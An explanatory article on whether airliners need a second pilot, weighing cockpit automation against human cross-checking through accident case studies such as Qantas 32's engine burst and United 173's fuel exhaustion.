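# Multi-person crews and automated systems: what a second human judgement adds when complex systems fail

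## Airline crews, cockpit automation and the dispute over the second pilot

A large airliner carries at least two pilots, although automatic systems do most of the flying. Several manufacturers want to change that. One proposal would leave a single pilot at the controls for hours at a time during cruise, and another is for an airliner that needs only one pilot from take-off to landing. The dispute is partly about money and partly about what happens if the only pilot collapses. It is also about whether two people, each judging a failing aircraft for themselves, will catch mistakes that one person or the automatic systems would miss, which is harder to measure.

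### Who does what in the cockpit

The two pilots are a captain, who commands the flight, and a first officer. On each flight, one is the *pilot flying*, who controls the aircraft. The other is the *pilot monitoring*, who watches, checks, runs the checklists and usually handles the radio. Captains and first officers swap these roles, so the pilot monitoring is sometimes the captain.

Johnson, in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, summarised a NASA task analysis of how two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying mostly does continuous work with eyes up, steering and navigating. The pilot monitoring does separate, shorter jobs with head down, such as handling messages and aircraft systems. The analysts expected a lone pilot to run into trouble near airports, before departure, during checklists and in non-normal events, meaning failures or situations outside routine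 flight that call for a special procedure or a decision. *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, from the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American pilots' union, describes checking the pilot flying for errors or mental decline as another key part of the monitoring pilot's job.

An autopilot holds a height, a heading and a speed, or follows a route that the pilots have entered into a computer. Harris (2023), in *Single-pilot airline operations*, notes that pilots often steer by hand only while taxiing, taking off and starting the climb, and that on many flights automation also handles the approach and landing. The autopilot does not decide to divert for a sick passenger or work out why two instruments disagree. Harris separates automation, which carries out well-defined tasks with predetermined responses, from autonomous systems, which can adapt within limits to situations that nobody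 programmed them for. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction, on the basis that automation always gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

Automation can create work as well as remove it. CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2021), a booklet from Australia's aviation regulator, quotes the former US accident investigator John Lauber, who gathered published comments to the effect that automation "increases, decreases and redistributes workload".

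Two pilots are of little use to each other if one of them keeps quiet. Crew resource management (CRM) is training and practice in using all the available people, information and equipment, including how to speak up and listen. Airlines took these skills much more seriously after 1977, when two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people.

### From five to two

Early long-range airliners had up to five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer (Australian Aviation, *Single pilot operations = single point of failure*, 2023). Sources differ on crew size in the jets of the 1950s. AirlineRatings' *How have aircraft cockpits changed over the decades* (2017) gives a crew of five for the Boeing 314 flying boat in 1939 and four for the first Boeing 707s in the 1950s, whereas *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations* gives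 five for jets of that decade. Crew sizes probably varied by airline and route.

Airlines dropped the radio operator first, once pilots could speak to the ground by voice instead of in Morse code. The navigator, who on the early 707 still took star sightings through a dome in the roof, left in the early 1960s as electronic navigation took over. The flight engineer, who managed fuel, engines, electrics and hydraulics, lasted longest. That job disappeared when manufacturers replaced dials with screens and had computers monitor the systems. On an Airbus, a display called ECAM now reports each failure to the pilots and lists the steps for dealing with it. *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit* links these screens to the drop from three crew to two, and adds that pilots' workload shifted more than it shrank.

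By the account of ALPA, the pilots' union, Boeing at first required three people on the 737 in the late 1960s, partly because of union policy. The union wanted a third person to help if a crew member was incapacitated and during busy moments such as diversions and instrument failures. It agreed to two pilots only after rigorous testing.

### One pilot for a while, one pilot throughout, or none

European rules now require two pilots on commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, apart from certain turboprops. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, studied what would happen if the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relaxed them. Three ideas are easy to run together here:

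- **Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO).** Two pilots are aboard and both work the take-off and landing. During cruise one rests while the other flies alone, for an expected 120 to 150 minutes at a stretch. The aim is to need fewer pilots on long-haul flights, some of which now carry three or four.
- **Single-pilot operations (SiPO).** One pilot flies a large airliner for the whole flight, with more automation and some help from the ground.
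- **Full automation.** No pilot is aboard, and machines do the flying and make the decisions in the air.

American researchers usually write "reduced crew operations" for roughly the first of these and shorten the second to SPO.

The differences matter because each proposal limits the second pilot's judgement in a different way. Under eMCO, the second pilot is asleep, but a colleague can wake them. Under SiPO, the second pilot leaves the cockpit but may still take part in the operation. Harris describes designs that move them to a ground station. NASA tested a similar arrangement by having crews fly difficult diversions side by side and then in separate rooms with an open microphone. Johnson reports little difference in how well they flew, but when separated, the pilots were confused much more often about what the other was doing. A second pilot may therefore still be able to contribute their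 judgement from some distance, but with poorer coordination.

Arguments against flying with one pilot are often arguments against flying with none. Richard Champion de Crespigny was captain of Qantas 32, an Airbus A380 that landed safely in 2010 after an engine exploded. Aerospace America asked him how the flight would have ended with a single pilot who then collapsed. "We're dead," he answered. His answer concerns automation flying alone, and it leaves open how one healthy pilot would have done. Unions have a reason to link the two proposals. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they fear single-pilot flights will lead to flights with no pilot at all.

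EASA requires an equivalent level of safety, meaning that whoever proposes a new way of operating must show that it is at least as safe as the present one. Rutten and colleagues doubt that current technology can replace a second pilot's checks on every task.

### The argument for a second judgement

The case for keeping two pilots because they may disagree runs like this:

1. Some failures put an aircraft into a state that its designers did not foresee.
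2. Automation responds according to what its designers expected.
3. People who face such a state read it in different ways.
4. Where their readings differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the crew has a reason to look again.
5. A person alone has nobody to differ with.

This argument combines several people's work. De Crespigny comes closest to making the whole case. He argues that sensors and software missed damage that his crew inferred, and that a lone pilot is a single point of failure. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) provide much of the support for the claim about unforeseen failures in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Harris provides the account of automation. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* calls what a lone pilot loses "social redundancy",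 meaning that two pilots keep adjusting each other's picture of the situation and notice when the other's performance drifts.

Unforeseen failures do happen. In April 1984 Eastern Airlines Flight 494 had just left Atlanta when the right engine's thrust reverser, a device for slowing down after landing, opened in the air and the DC-9 rolled to the right. No procedure covered the situation. The two pilots shut the engine down, managed a climbing turn just above stall speed, and landed back at the airport. ALPA fairly cites the flight as proof of what crews can do, but its account does not show that the pilots disagreed about anything, and one good pilot might have reached the same answer.

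The claim about automation holds for the rule-following systems that Harris describes. It is weaker for autonomous systems, which he expects to handle some situations their designers did not anticipate. Anyone who believes that autonomous systems will soon interpret an unfamiliar failure as well as a pilot does can reject the argument on that ground. De Crespigny thinks such systems are decades away.

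Two people can read a failure differently, but a crew has to give them the chance to do so. Sarter and colleagues describe a routine for surprising events in which the captain first takes the controls and the radio, then says how the situation looks, and then asks the first officer, "What are you finding?" They present the question as a way to get an independent assessment, but it is only partly independent because the first officer has just heard the captain's view.

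TransAsia Airways Flight 235 shows what can happen when pilots don't check each other's actions. In February 2015, a fault cut power to one of the aircraft's two propellers shortly after take-off from Taipei. The crew misdiagnosed the problem and shut down the working engine. Forty-three of the 58 people aboard died. With two pilots and an observer in the cockpit, the crew had a chance to catch the error, but Sarter and colleagues list acting without a cross-check among its failings.

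The case for a second pilot depends on how often both pilots make the same mistake. Suppose that each pilot misreads one unusual failure in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread about one failure in a hundred. If they always misread the same failures, both will be wrong about one in ten, and the second pilot will catch none of the first pilot's mistakes. Errors that two people share more often than chance would produce are called *correlated errors*. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of weighing other information, can lead two pilots to make them. When the pilots disagree, they know that at least one of them is wrong, but they still have to find out who.

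### Four uses of a second pilot

The second pilot provides at least four safeguards, and one can fail while others still work, though much of the public argument treats them as a single safeguard.

The simplest thing a second pilot provides is a replacement. If one pilot is incapacitated, meaning partly or completely unable to do the job, the other takes over. Harris cites a rate for US airline pilots in the 1990s of 0.058 incapacitations or impairments per 100,000 flight hours, or about one in 1.7 million hours. Two non-fatal accidents followed. Those pilots had a colleague beside them, so the figures are not evidence of how the same events would have ended with one pilot.

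The second pilot also takes a share of the work. In 2015 the crew of ExpressJet Flight 4291 lost both air data computers among thunderstorms, and with them many reliable instrument readings. The captain flew while the first officer ran the procedures. Harris points out that leading a crew also takes effort, so a second pilot adds spare capacity but does not halve the workload. When NASA had airline pilots fly whole simulated flights alone, they made only minor errors, but they felt that they could not have managed in bad weather, at an unfamiliar airport or with any non-normal event.

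In a *cross-check*, one person verifies another's action, reading or decision. Often the right answer is set beforehand, such as the cleared altitude or the correct switch, and the checker only has to compare against it. Harris expects automation to take over many of these comparisons.

The second pilot can also offer a different interpretation of what is wrong when no one has the answer yet. Only this and the cross-check involve competing judgement. A replacement could think exactly like the person replaced and do just as well, and a helper with no opinions could share the work.

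In an emergency, one person may do several of these jobs. On American Airlines Flight 1400, the captain called an off-duty pilot to the cockpit, who dealt with the cabin crew and passengers, confirmed that the aircraft had lost all hydraulic pressure, and helped diagnose a problem with the nose landing gear. Extra pilots who happened to be aboard helped in similar ways in half of the fourteen accidents that Sarter and colleagues examined. The sample cannot show how often extra pilots make a difference, because the researchers chose accidents in which crews had prevented something worse.

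### The case for fewer pilots

Harris puts pilots at almost 7 percent of an airline's operating costs and cites estimates that removing one from the cockpit would save 2 to 4 percent of the cost of a flight. The upper estimate is ALPA's own. For an aircraft like the Boeing 737-300, the saving might be between $1.25 million and $4.38 million over 25 years. Pilots may also be hard to find, since Boeing expected airlines to need 612,000 new ones between 2021 and 2040. But SiPO needs people on the ground, and most of the saving is lost if each flight needs its own ground pilot. Rutten and colleagues currently expect no economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators also let crews work longer hours.

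Advocates of smaller crews say the saving need not make flying less safe. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues argue in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO* that a properly designed system could cut costs and keep today's level of safety. Sheridan notes in *Human-Automation Interaction in Single Pilot Carrier Operation* that single pilots have long flown aircraft with up to 19 passengers outside the big airlines.

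Supporters of single-pilot airliners can also point to crew error. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, cites statistics that name the flight crew as a causal factor in over 60 percent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. But the paper adds that hardly any data exist on how many accidents crews avert. Without those data, we can learn little from the 60 percent figure about whether pilots make flying safer or more dangerous, and nothing about whether one pilot would do better than two.

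Harris reports that observers on US airline flights counted an average of 3.2 checklist errors, 5.2 errors in primary procedures and 6.5 monitoring errors per flight. The crews caught and corrected only 18 percent. This low rate seriously challenges the assumption that a second pilot sees what the first has missed, but it is less damaging than it looks because 89 percent of the errors had no discernible bad outcome. In other observations, nearly half of captains' errors were deliberate departures from the rules, which a colleague may notice and let pass. The flights were also routine, so the figures show how well pilots check each other's work but provide almost no evidence about how two people interpret a failure that neither has seen before.

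The most intuitive argument for removing the second pilot is that airlines have already removed three people from the cockpit and flying kept getting safer. *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit* records a steady fall in accidents from 1992, despite growing passenger numbers, but calls the net effect of the technology on safety "not clear-cut". Engines, warning systems and training also improved over the same decades. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) uses the same kind of record to argue the opposite, crediting the long run of safe flying in the United States partly to having at least two pilots. The record gives neither side strong evidence, because better machines and two-pilot crews nearly always flew together. The earlier cuts, from five people down to two, also left somebody in the cockpit who could disagree with the captain, which a cut to one would not.

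## Qantas Flight 32: five pilots in a damaged A380

Captain Richard de Crespigny had four other pilots in the cockpit when an engine burst on 4 November 2010. None of the 469 people aboard reported an injury. This flight ought to show whether the judgement of several people matters when a failure occurs that the automation's designers did not expect.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for more than two and a half years. Its report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), covers the machinery in great detail but gives much less detail about what the pilots said to each other. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. After landing, the crew could not shut down one of the engines, so the recorder stayed powered and recorded over the engine failure and the discussion that followed. The surviving audio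 begins on the approach. Investigators reconstructed the earlier part from the pilots' memories and from data on which screens they had looked at.

### The burst and the five pilots

Qantas 32 left Singapore's Changi Airport for Sydney at 9:57 a.m. About four minutes later, as it climbed through 7,000 feet, the pilots heard two loud bangs. Oil from a cracked pipe had caught fire in the No. 2 engine, the inner one on the left wing, and heated a turbine disc until it came away from its shaft. The disc then sped up until it burst. Pieces of it went through the wing and belly and damaged about 650 wires.

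Designers plan for a burst disc. They route the wiring for a system and its backup separately, so that a fragment that cuts one should miss the other. To get an aircraft approved, they also work out what fragments of several standard sizes could hit, one case at a time. On Qantas 32, one fragment cut wiring in the front of the left wing, and another, on a different path, cut a bundle in the belly that held the backups for some of the same systems. The ATSB found that the damage went beyond what the approved method modelled. The failure therefore put the aircraft into a state its designers had not foreseen, and the argument for a second judgement depends on such states occurring.

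De Crespigny was the pilot flying. The first officer, Matt Hicks, worked through the failures on ECAM, and the second officer, Mark Johnson, was aboard to relieve the others on the long flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the other two pilots were captains. One was carrying out de Crespigny's annual route check, and the other, David Evans, was supervising the checker.

This crew was unusual. The five pilots had more than 72,000 flying hours between them, and de Crespigny had the fewest on the A380, with 570 against 806 to 1,346 for the others. Two of them were there to assess him, so pointing out his mistakes was close to being their job. He also asks for correction. *Group captain*, an article in the Australian regulator's magazine *Flight Safety Australia*, quotes what he tells other pilots before a flight: "I am the captain but I'm going to make mistakes." A junior first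 officer alone with a captain less open to correction might well keep quiet.

### Fifty minutes of procedures

The first ECAM message reported an overheating turbine in engine 2. The procedure was to pull that engine back to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. Partway through, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message came back and the 30 seconds started again. The crew shut the engine down. They tried twice to fire each of its two extinguisher bottles but got no confirmation that either had worked. An inspection later showed that one had. The cut wires had stopped the other from firing and prevented the pilots from seeing the result.

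ECAM ranks failures and displays the procedure for the most urgent one first. If a more urgent failure occurs, its procedure replaces the one on the screen. The pilot monitoring reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. For some switches, both pilots must identify the right control before either operates it, as a cross-check.

That works well for a few failures, but Qantas 32 had many. Some fuel procedures reappeared after the crew had finished them, because one step reset the fuel-quantity computers and this recalled the procedures. At one point the fuel page stayed on the screen for eight minutes while the pilots tried to understand a procedure before acting on it. The ATSB estimates that the initial procedures took about 50 minutes in all. In its reconstruction, the crew reached the end of the message list after about 36 minutes and then reviewed the aircraft's condition.

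In *Technical*, de Crespigny (2015) admits that the fuel system overwhelmed him. He had been trying to follow everything that had failed. According to Flight Safety Australia, amid the failures he remembered that during the Apollo 13 emergency in 1970, the flight director Gene Kranz told his team to stop worrying about what had gone wrong and concentrate on what still worked.

The flight data fit this account reasonably well. Once the crew had finished the message list and started the auxiliary generator in the tail, the system pages stopped changing automatically. For almost half an hour the pilots called up one system after another by hand, which they remembered doing to find out what was damaged and what still worked. This was a good way to simplify an overwhelming problem. But de Crespigny got the idea from Apollo 13, not from being corrected by someone else in the cockpit, and a pilot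 flying alone could do the same with enough presence of mind.

### Holding, and leaving the fuel alone

Soon after the burst, the pilots discussed whether to return to Singapore at once, climb, or hold near the airport. The ATSB lists these options but does not record who favoured which. The pilots chose to hold because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel. They told air traffic control that they needed about 30 minutes, and after more discussion they asked for a holding area within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of Changi. Controllers put them in a racetrack pattern at 7,400 feet.

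Holding was dangerous because fuel was leaking from the wing, nobody knew the full extent of the damage, and something else could fail at any minute. De Crespigny was worried enough about losing all the engines that he prepared for it with a manoeuvre he calls an Armstrong Spiral. But landing immediately would have meant putting down a very heavy aircraft without knowing how well its brakes or flight controls worked. The crew could also reverse a decision to hold soon after making it, since they recalled reconsidering it frequently and checking how much fuel was left.

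The early engine-failure procedure had included starting a transfer of fuel between tanks. When a string of fuel messages followed, the crew decided not to start any more transfers, because they could not be sure that the fuel system was intact and pumping fuel through a damaged system might have lost more of it. Without further transfers, one wing would be heavier than the other. The crew could not dump fuel either, because the burst had also disabled the system for doing so.

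Their caution turned out to carry little risk. In April 2011 Airbus put one of the pilots and several officials in a simulator set up to behave like the damaged aircraft. Pilots kept control with every fuel imbalance they tried, and the effect on handling was minor. De Crespigny says investigators later told him the fuel computers were so badly compromised that ECAM could never have given valid guidance about fuel that day. This is the clearest case on the flight of people being right not to act on what the automatic systems offered. The record doesn't show whether the pilots reached that decision through disagreement or whether all five were simply wary of a fuel system in that condition.

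### Looking at the wing

While the other pilots worked on the procedures, the second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the tail camera view on the entertainment screen, which showed fuel streaming from the left wing. The second officer went down to the main deck, saw the damage and a trail of fuel about half a metre wide, and came back to report. He could not see the burst part of the engine from any window.

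The pilots learned things from this that the cockpit displays could not show, but they learned them late. The cabin service manager, Michael von Reth, was sitting at the door nearest the engine and saw it break apart. He and his colleagues tried to call the cockpit straight away, including on the emergency channel, which sounds a horn. The pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. None of the five people in the cockpit recognised the call. The ATSB blamed the sound of the horn and the position of its accompanying light, which would have misled a crew of any size.

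### Two healthy pumps

The crew found it hardest to decide whether to trust ECAM when it came to the hydraulics. The A380 has two main hydraulic systems, which power the flight controls, landing gear and brakes. Each engine has two hydraulic pumps. Those on the two left engines power the Green system, and those on the two right engines power the Yellow system. Some controls also have electrical backups.

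The ECAM procedures first called for the crew to shut down the Green hydraulic system, which seemed reasonable because the burst engine was on the left. They then called for disconnecting both hydraulic pumps on engine 4, the outer engine on the right wing, a step the crew could not reverse in flight. Hicks was reaching for the button when de Crespigny stopped him and asked, "Can we all please think about this for ten seconds?" It made no sense to de Crespigny that an explosion on the left wing should require switching off pumps on the right.

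De Crespigny asked the other pilots what they thought but kept the decision for himself. According to the ATSB's timeline, the crew brought up the engine page about nine minutes after the first warning and the hydraulic page two minutes later, to see whether engines 3 and 4 or the Yellow system were damaged. The pilots concluded that ECAM was probably working properly and decided to follow the procedures as they appeared. De Crespigny reasoned that metal filings or other contamination from engine 4's pumps might spread and ruin the pumps on engine 3. Hicks disconnected engine 4's pumps, which left the aircraft with two engine-driven pumps.

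Both disconnected pumps were healthy. The Yellow system had lost no fluid, and damaged wiring had cut off the monitoring of engine 4's pumps. Green had lost no fluid either. All the pilots had watched its level fall to zero on the display, but de Crespigny learned six months later that the reservoir had been full at the end of the flight. He now thinks they may not have needed to shut down engine 1's pumps. Losing Green pressure put more ailerons and spoilers out of action and forced the crew to lower the landing gear by gravity.

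The crew's approach is hard to fault. One pilot noticed something odd and stopped the action before it became irreversible, then everyone had a say and the crew looked for more information, but they still reached the wrong conclusion about the state of the pumps. In *QF32 Book*, de Crespigny (2012) tells a reader of his book that his first rule is "Never act on a single indication." The rule depends on other indications being independent, and that day they were not. The monitoring computers, the overhead panel and the system diagrams normally use separate sensors, but he and the ATSB suspect that severed and shorting wires fed bad data to all of them. Five pilots looking at displays with a common fault will tend to make the same mistake. Their best clue from outside those displays was that engine 4 was on the undamaged wing, and they judged it too weak to act on.

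De Crespigny still defends the decision, saying that the crew had enough hydraulic power in reserve and that protecting engine 3's pumps mattered most. Airbus told the ATSB that every ECAM message that day was valid because each was associated with an actual condition of the aircraft, while de Crespigny says that many of the checklists were incorrect. Both can be true, because a message may correctly reflect a lost signal and still lead to a procedure that switches off a working pump.

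In *Decision-Making at Work*, Shorrock lists the trade-off between compliance and creativity among those this crew had to make. They followed procedure on the hydraulics but departed from the usual course on the fuel. The fuel decision looks better in hindsight, and they also had visible damage to base it on. The ATSB doesn't say how much the second officer's report influenced that decision.

### Why a lighter aircraft needed more runway

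Before landing, the crew had to know whether the aircraft could stop on Changi's 4,000-metre runway. It weighed about 432 tonnes, 41 tonnes over its normal maximum landing weight. De Crespigny writes that the structure could take this weight if the touchdown was gentle enough, but he worried about the length of the runway. The flaps and slats at the front of the wings would not extend, some of the brakes and spoilers had failed, and only one engine could give reverse thrust.

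The captain's and first officer's terminals took the aircraft's weight and its list of failures automatically from other systems. The extra pilots used a third laptop, from the back of the cockpit, and typed everything in. They entered the maximum landing weight of 391 tonnes instead of the actual weight, along with the runway, the weather and nine failed systems. The software returned "no result" because the distance it had calculated was longer than the runway.

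They reran the calculation with the actual weight, and this time it showed the aircraft stopping with 100 metres to spare. Adding 41 tonnes had shortened the predicted landing distance, which makes no physical sense.

The explanation lies in how the program added its safety margin. It multiplied a basic landing distance by factors for the failed systems. It also used an *operational coefficient*, which allows for the difference between an average pilot's landing and a perfect one. Above the maximum landing weight, the program applied this coefficient once, but at or below that weight, it applied the coefficient again for every failed system.

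Call the basic distance D, the combined factor for the failures F, and the coefficient c. If the factors simply multiply, as the ATSB's description suggests, the two calculations with nine failures look like this:

- **Above the maximum landing weight:** D × F × c
- **At or below it:** D × F × c⁹

The ATSB does not give the value of c, but if it were 1.05, applying it once would add 5 percent to the distance, and applying it nine times would add about 55 percent. A heavier aircraft has a longer basic distance, but that increase was too small to offset the repeated margin that the program applied to the lighter one.

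Airbus later calculated that the aircraft could have stopped in 2,300 metres, and the pilots in its simulator also stopped with plenty of room:

| Source of the figure | Runway needed or used | Runway left over |
|---|---|---|
| Software, at 391 tonnes | More than 4,000 m | None ("no result") |
| Software, at 432 tonnes | 3,900 m | 100 m |
| The actual landing | About 3,850 m | About 150 m |
| Simulator landings | 2,500 to 3,000 m | 1,000 to 1,500 m |
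| Airbus's later calculation | 2,300 m | 1,700 m |

Airbus's figure assumes maximum braking all the way to a stop. De Crespigny did not brake that hard throughout, and the ATSB thinks this probably explains most of the gap. He did not need to, and hard braking has its own risks. The aircraft could have stopped much sooner, so the 150 metres left at the end are a poor guide to how close the flight came to disaster.

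The ATSB warned that a crew that accepted "no result" might have diverted to another airport or stayed in the air to burn fuel. Burning fuel could have made the calculated result worse, because the program would have started multiplying the margins again as soon as the aircraft's weight fell to the maximum for landing. Airbus issued a correction in October 2011 so that the results would be consistent at any weight.

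The crew got past the machine's bad answer by questioning its inputs. That gives some support for keeping human judgement in the cockpit, but weaker support for having several people there, because the extra pilots entered the unhelpful weight in the first place and the ATSB says only that "the crew" recalculated. One pilot may have noticed another's choice of weight, or the person at the keyboard may have tried a different number. Either way, having someone else do the typing left the captain and first officer free for other work.

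### Flying the approach

Before leaving the holding pattern, de Crespigny disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand to see how the aircraft responded. He tested it again each time the crew changed its configuration for landing. The crew asked for a long final approach, and controllers lined them up 20 nautical miles from the runway. The handling checks were valuable because they did not depend on the damaged monitoring system. If the aircraft had become hard to control with the flaps out, the crew would have found out while it still had height to recover.

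Much of the automation also worked well. The autopilot kept working after the burst, and de Crespigny used it to fly the aircraft while the crew dealt with ECAM. Without it, he would have had to fly by hand for over an hour and a half while deciding how to handle the fuel and hydraulic problems. Automatic brakes locked the damaged slats in place. The electrical system found a new supply for one of the two circuits that had lost their generators. It failed to do so for the other because its control unit still sensed current from the dead engine's generator and kept the circuit isolated.

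The automatic thrust control had failed at the start, so de Crespigny managed the speed himself by setting the two outer engines to equal thrust and adjusting engine 3. The autopilot dropped out twice on the approach, both times because of the angle at which the wing met the air. After the second time, at about 800 feet, he left it off and flew the rest by hand. Two alerts warned that the aircraft was getting too slow, and he added thrust. A stall warning sounded three feet above the runway. Airbus later confirmed that the aircraft had kept its safety margins and that all three warnings were genuine, unlike the false hydraulic readings the crew had received earlier.

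Qantas 32 touched down one hour and 50 minutes after take-off.

### A running engine and leaking fuel

The aircraft was still in danger after it stopped. Fuel was pouring from the left wing, the brakes were at 900°C and getting hotter, and most of the cockpit screens went blank when the crew shut down the engines. The fire commander asked them to shut down engine 1 as well. The first officer answered that they already had, but the commander, who could see the aircraft from outside, correctly insisted that the engine was still running. Firefighters had to use foam to stop it, about three hours after landing.

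The pilots then had to decide whether to send 440 passengers down the escape slides. De Crespigny told the Flight Safety Foundation that people might break their hips on the slides, slip on fuel or foam, or get sucked into the running engine. The crew kept everyone aboard, with cabin staff ready at the doors in case of fire, until stairs arrived on the right-hand side. The ATSB judged this probably the safest option.

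During the wait, an electronic signal in the cabin wrongly called for an evacuation. Von Reth recalled that a more experienced colleague had to tell one flight attendant to disregard it. No other account of the flight has such a clear example of one crew member stopping another from following a false automated command.

### Would two pilots have been enough?

The ATSB found that the extra pilots gave valuable help with announcements, contact with the cabin and inspecting the damage. But it concluded that without them, the captain and first officer "would have likely responded to the situation in a similar manner". They would have needed other ways to gather information, and might have stayed in the air longer or skipped tasks that were not essential to safety. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have affected the flight's safety, because the crew's training and Airbus's procedures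 required them to finish certain tasks before trying to land.

That is an opinion about something that never happened, and the ATSB had no recording of the discussions in which the extra pilots might have mattered most. It still deserves more weight than anyone else's, because the investigators had the flight data and the crew's recollections, and no stake in how many pilots airlines employ. Most of the details support their opinion. Von Reth could have described the wing over the interphone once he got through. The first officer could have run the landing calculation on a terminal that already had the aircraft's weight in it. The first officer and the captain also did most to settle the question of the pumps, when the first officer reached for the button and the captain stopped him.

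Qantas 32 is therefore poor evidence that an airliner needs more than two pilots, and limited evidence on whether it needs more than one. The ATSB compared the five pilots on board with a crew of two, and gave no view on how de Crespigny would have managed alone. The autopilot would have done much of the flying for him, but he would have had to read and carry out every procedure and check his own switch selections, with nobody to slow him down or take over if he became ill.

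Some designs for single-pilot airliners would give the pilot help from the ground, and this flight would have tested that arrangement severely. The aircraft had lost its satellite voice link. Qantas sent a text message about the failures it could see, and the crew had time only to acknowledge it. According to de Crespigny, the engineers on the ground thought that ECAM itself had failed and needed a reset. They were looking at data from the same damaged aircraft and, unlike the crew, could not look out of a window.

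Airbus's simulator session studied how the damaged aircraft handled, so it could not show what one pilot would miss that two would catch. The investigators accepted possible differences in the ECAM messages because they were not testing how pilots responded to them. To measure what a second pilot adds, researchers have to give the same failures to crews of different sizes, as NASA and the FAA later did.

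## United 232 and Air France 447: extra pilots with opposite results

The five pilots of Qantas 32 landed safely with no loss of life, but crews with extra pilots have also lost aircraft. On United Airlines Flight 232, in July 1989, an off-duty instructor helped a crew of three reach an airport in a DC-10 whose flight controls had stopped working. The plane crashed on landing, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. On Air France Flight 447, in June 2009, three pilots failed to recognise that their Airbus A330 had stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. The Air France jet was in much better condition than the DC-10, so the outcomes differed partly because of what the pilots understood and how they worked together.

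By 1989 United had been training its crews to work together for about ten years. The training was a response to accidents in the 1970s in which a junior crew member saw the danger but did not persuade the others.

### Out of fuel over Portland

At Tenerife in 1977, the flight engineer on the departing 747 asked whether the other jet had left the runway, and his captain told him it had. That exchange took seconds, whereas the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had about an hour in 1978.

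The DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978 with a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer in the cockpit. As the landing gear came down, the crew felt a thump and the aircraft swung to the right. Only the nose wheel's light turned green. The captain kept the aircraft circling while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people aboard.

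The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crew's discussion of fuel in *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). With about 7,000 pounds left, the captain told United's maintenance staff that he would hold for another 15 or 20 minutes and would not hurry the flight attendants. The first officer later asked the flight engineer, and then the captain, how much fuel they had. Both said 5,000 pounds. The captain then asked for landing data that assumed another 15 minutes in the air and 3,000 or 4,000 pounds of fuel at the end. The flight engineer objected that this was not enough and that 15 more minutes would leave them really low. The captain still had him tell United's staff at Portland that they would land with about 4,000 pounds.

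The captain sent the flight engineer to the cabin to check on the preparations. When he came back, he told the captain that they had about three thousand pounds of fuel left "and that's it". The captain said okay and moved on to what they should do with the fuel pumps if the landing gear collapsed. Some minutes later, the first officer told him that they were losing an engine, and when the captain asked why, he answered, "Fuel."

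The captain had the right numbers and had supplied some of them himself. The NTSB blamed him for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to what his crew told him about it. It found that the other two crew members contributed by either not fully grasping how critical the fuel situation was or not succeeding in conveying their concern.

Rank can lead to either failure. The captain sets the plan, so a junior who thinks it dangerous has to challenge a decision as well as report a fact. Asking how much fuel is left is a comfortable way to raise a worry because it doesn't imply that anyone has made a mistake, but the captain can answer and carry on. In the NTSB's account, neither junior told the captain that they had to land by a particular time. Rank can also make juniors doubt themselves. If a more experienced person looks at the same gauges and stays calm, a junior may conclude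 that there must be more time than there seems.

Nothing in the exchanges suggests that the captain was a bully, and he did not have to be one for this to happen. He answered questions and consulted the others throughout. One accident also cannot show how much of the failure was due to rank. The NTSB attributed the captain's inattention to his preoccupation with the landing gear, and the first officer spent part of the last half-hour discussing the gear and the evacuation with him. A crew of equals might have become preoccupied with the same problem.

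CRM training is meant for both sides of such conversations. *A Watershed Event*, in the magazine Flying, links the Portland crash to better communication and decision-making in cockpits. United seems to have started this training soon after the crash. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) on Flight 232 states that the airline had been teaching "cockpit resource management", an earlier name for CRM, for a decade.

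### Steering with two throttles

United 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet, a little over an hour out of Denver, when a disc in the tail engine burst. The plane, a DC-10, had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces and no manual backup, so the pilots needed at least one system to work. Debris cut the lines of two, and the force of the burst tore away parts of the third. United, the manufacturer and the FAA had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that crews needed no procedure for it.

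The first officer, who was flying, reported that he could not control the aircraft as it went into a descending right turn. The captain took over and found that it didn't respond to him either. He then reduced power on the left engine, and the wings began to level. From then on, the crew could steer only by changing the thrust of the two engines on the wings.

It was a very poor way to steer. More thrust on one side swings the nose towards the other side, which makes the aircraft roll and turn. Controlling height was harder. With its tail surfaces stuck, an aircraft tends to return to the one speed at which the forces on it balance. If it flies slower than that, the wings lift less, so it descends and speeds up. It then overshoots that speed, climbs, slows down and starts again. Each of these cycles, which engineers call a *phugoid*, took about a minute. The crew could damp them only with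 small, well-timed changes in thrust, which could take 20 to 40 seconds to work. They also could not slow to a normal landing speed.

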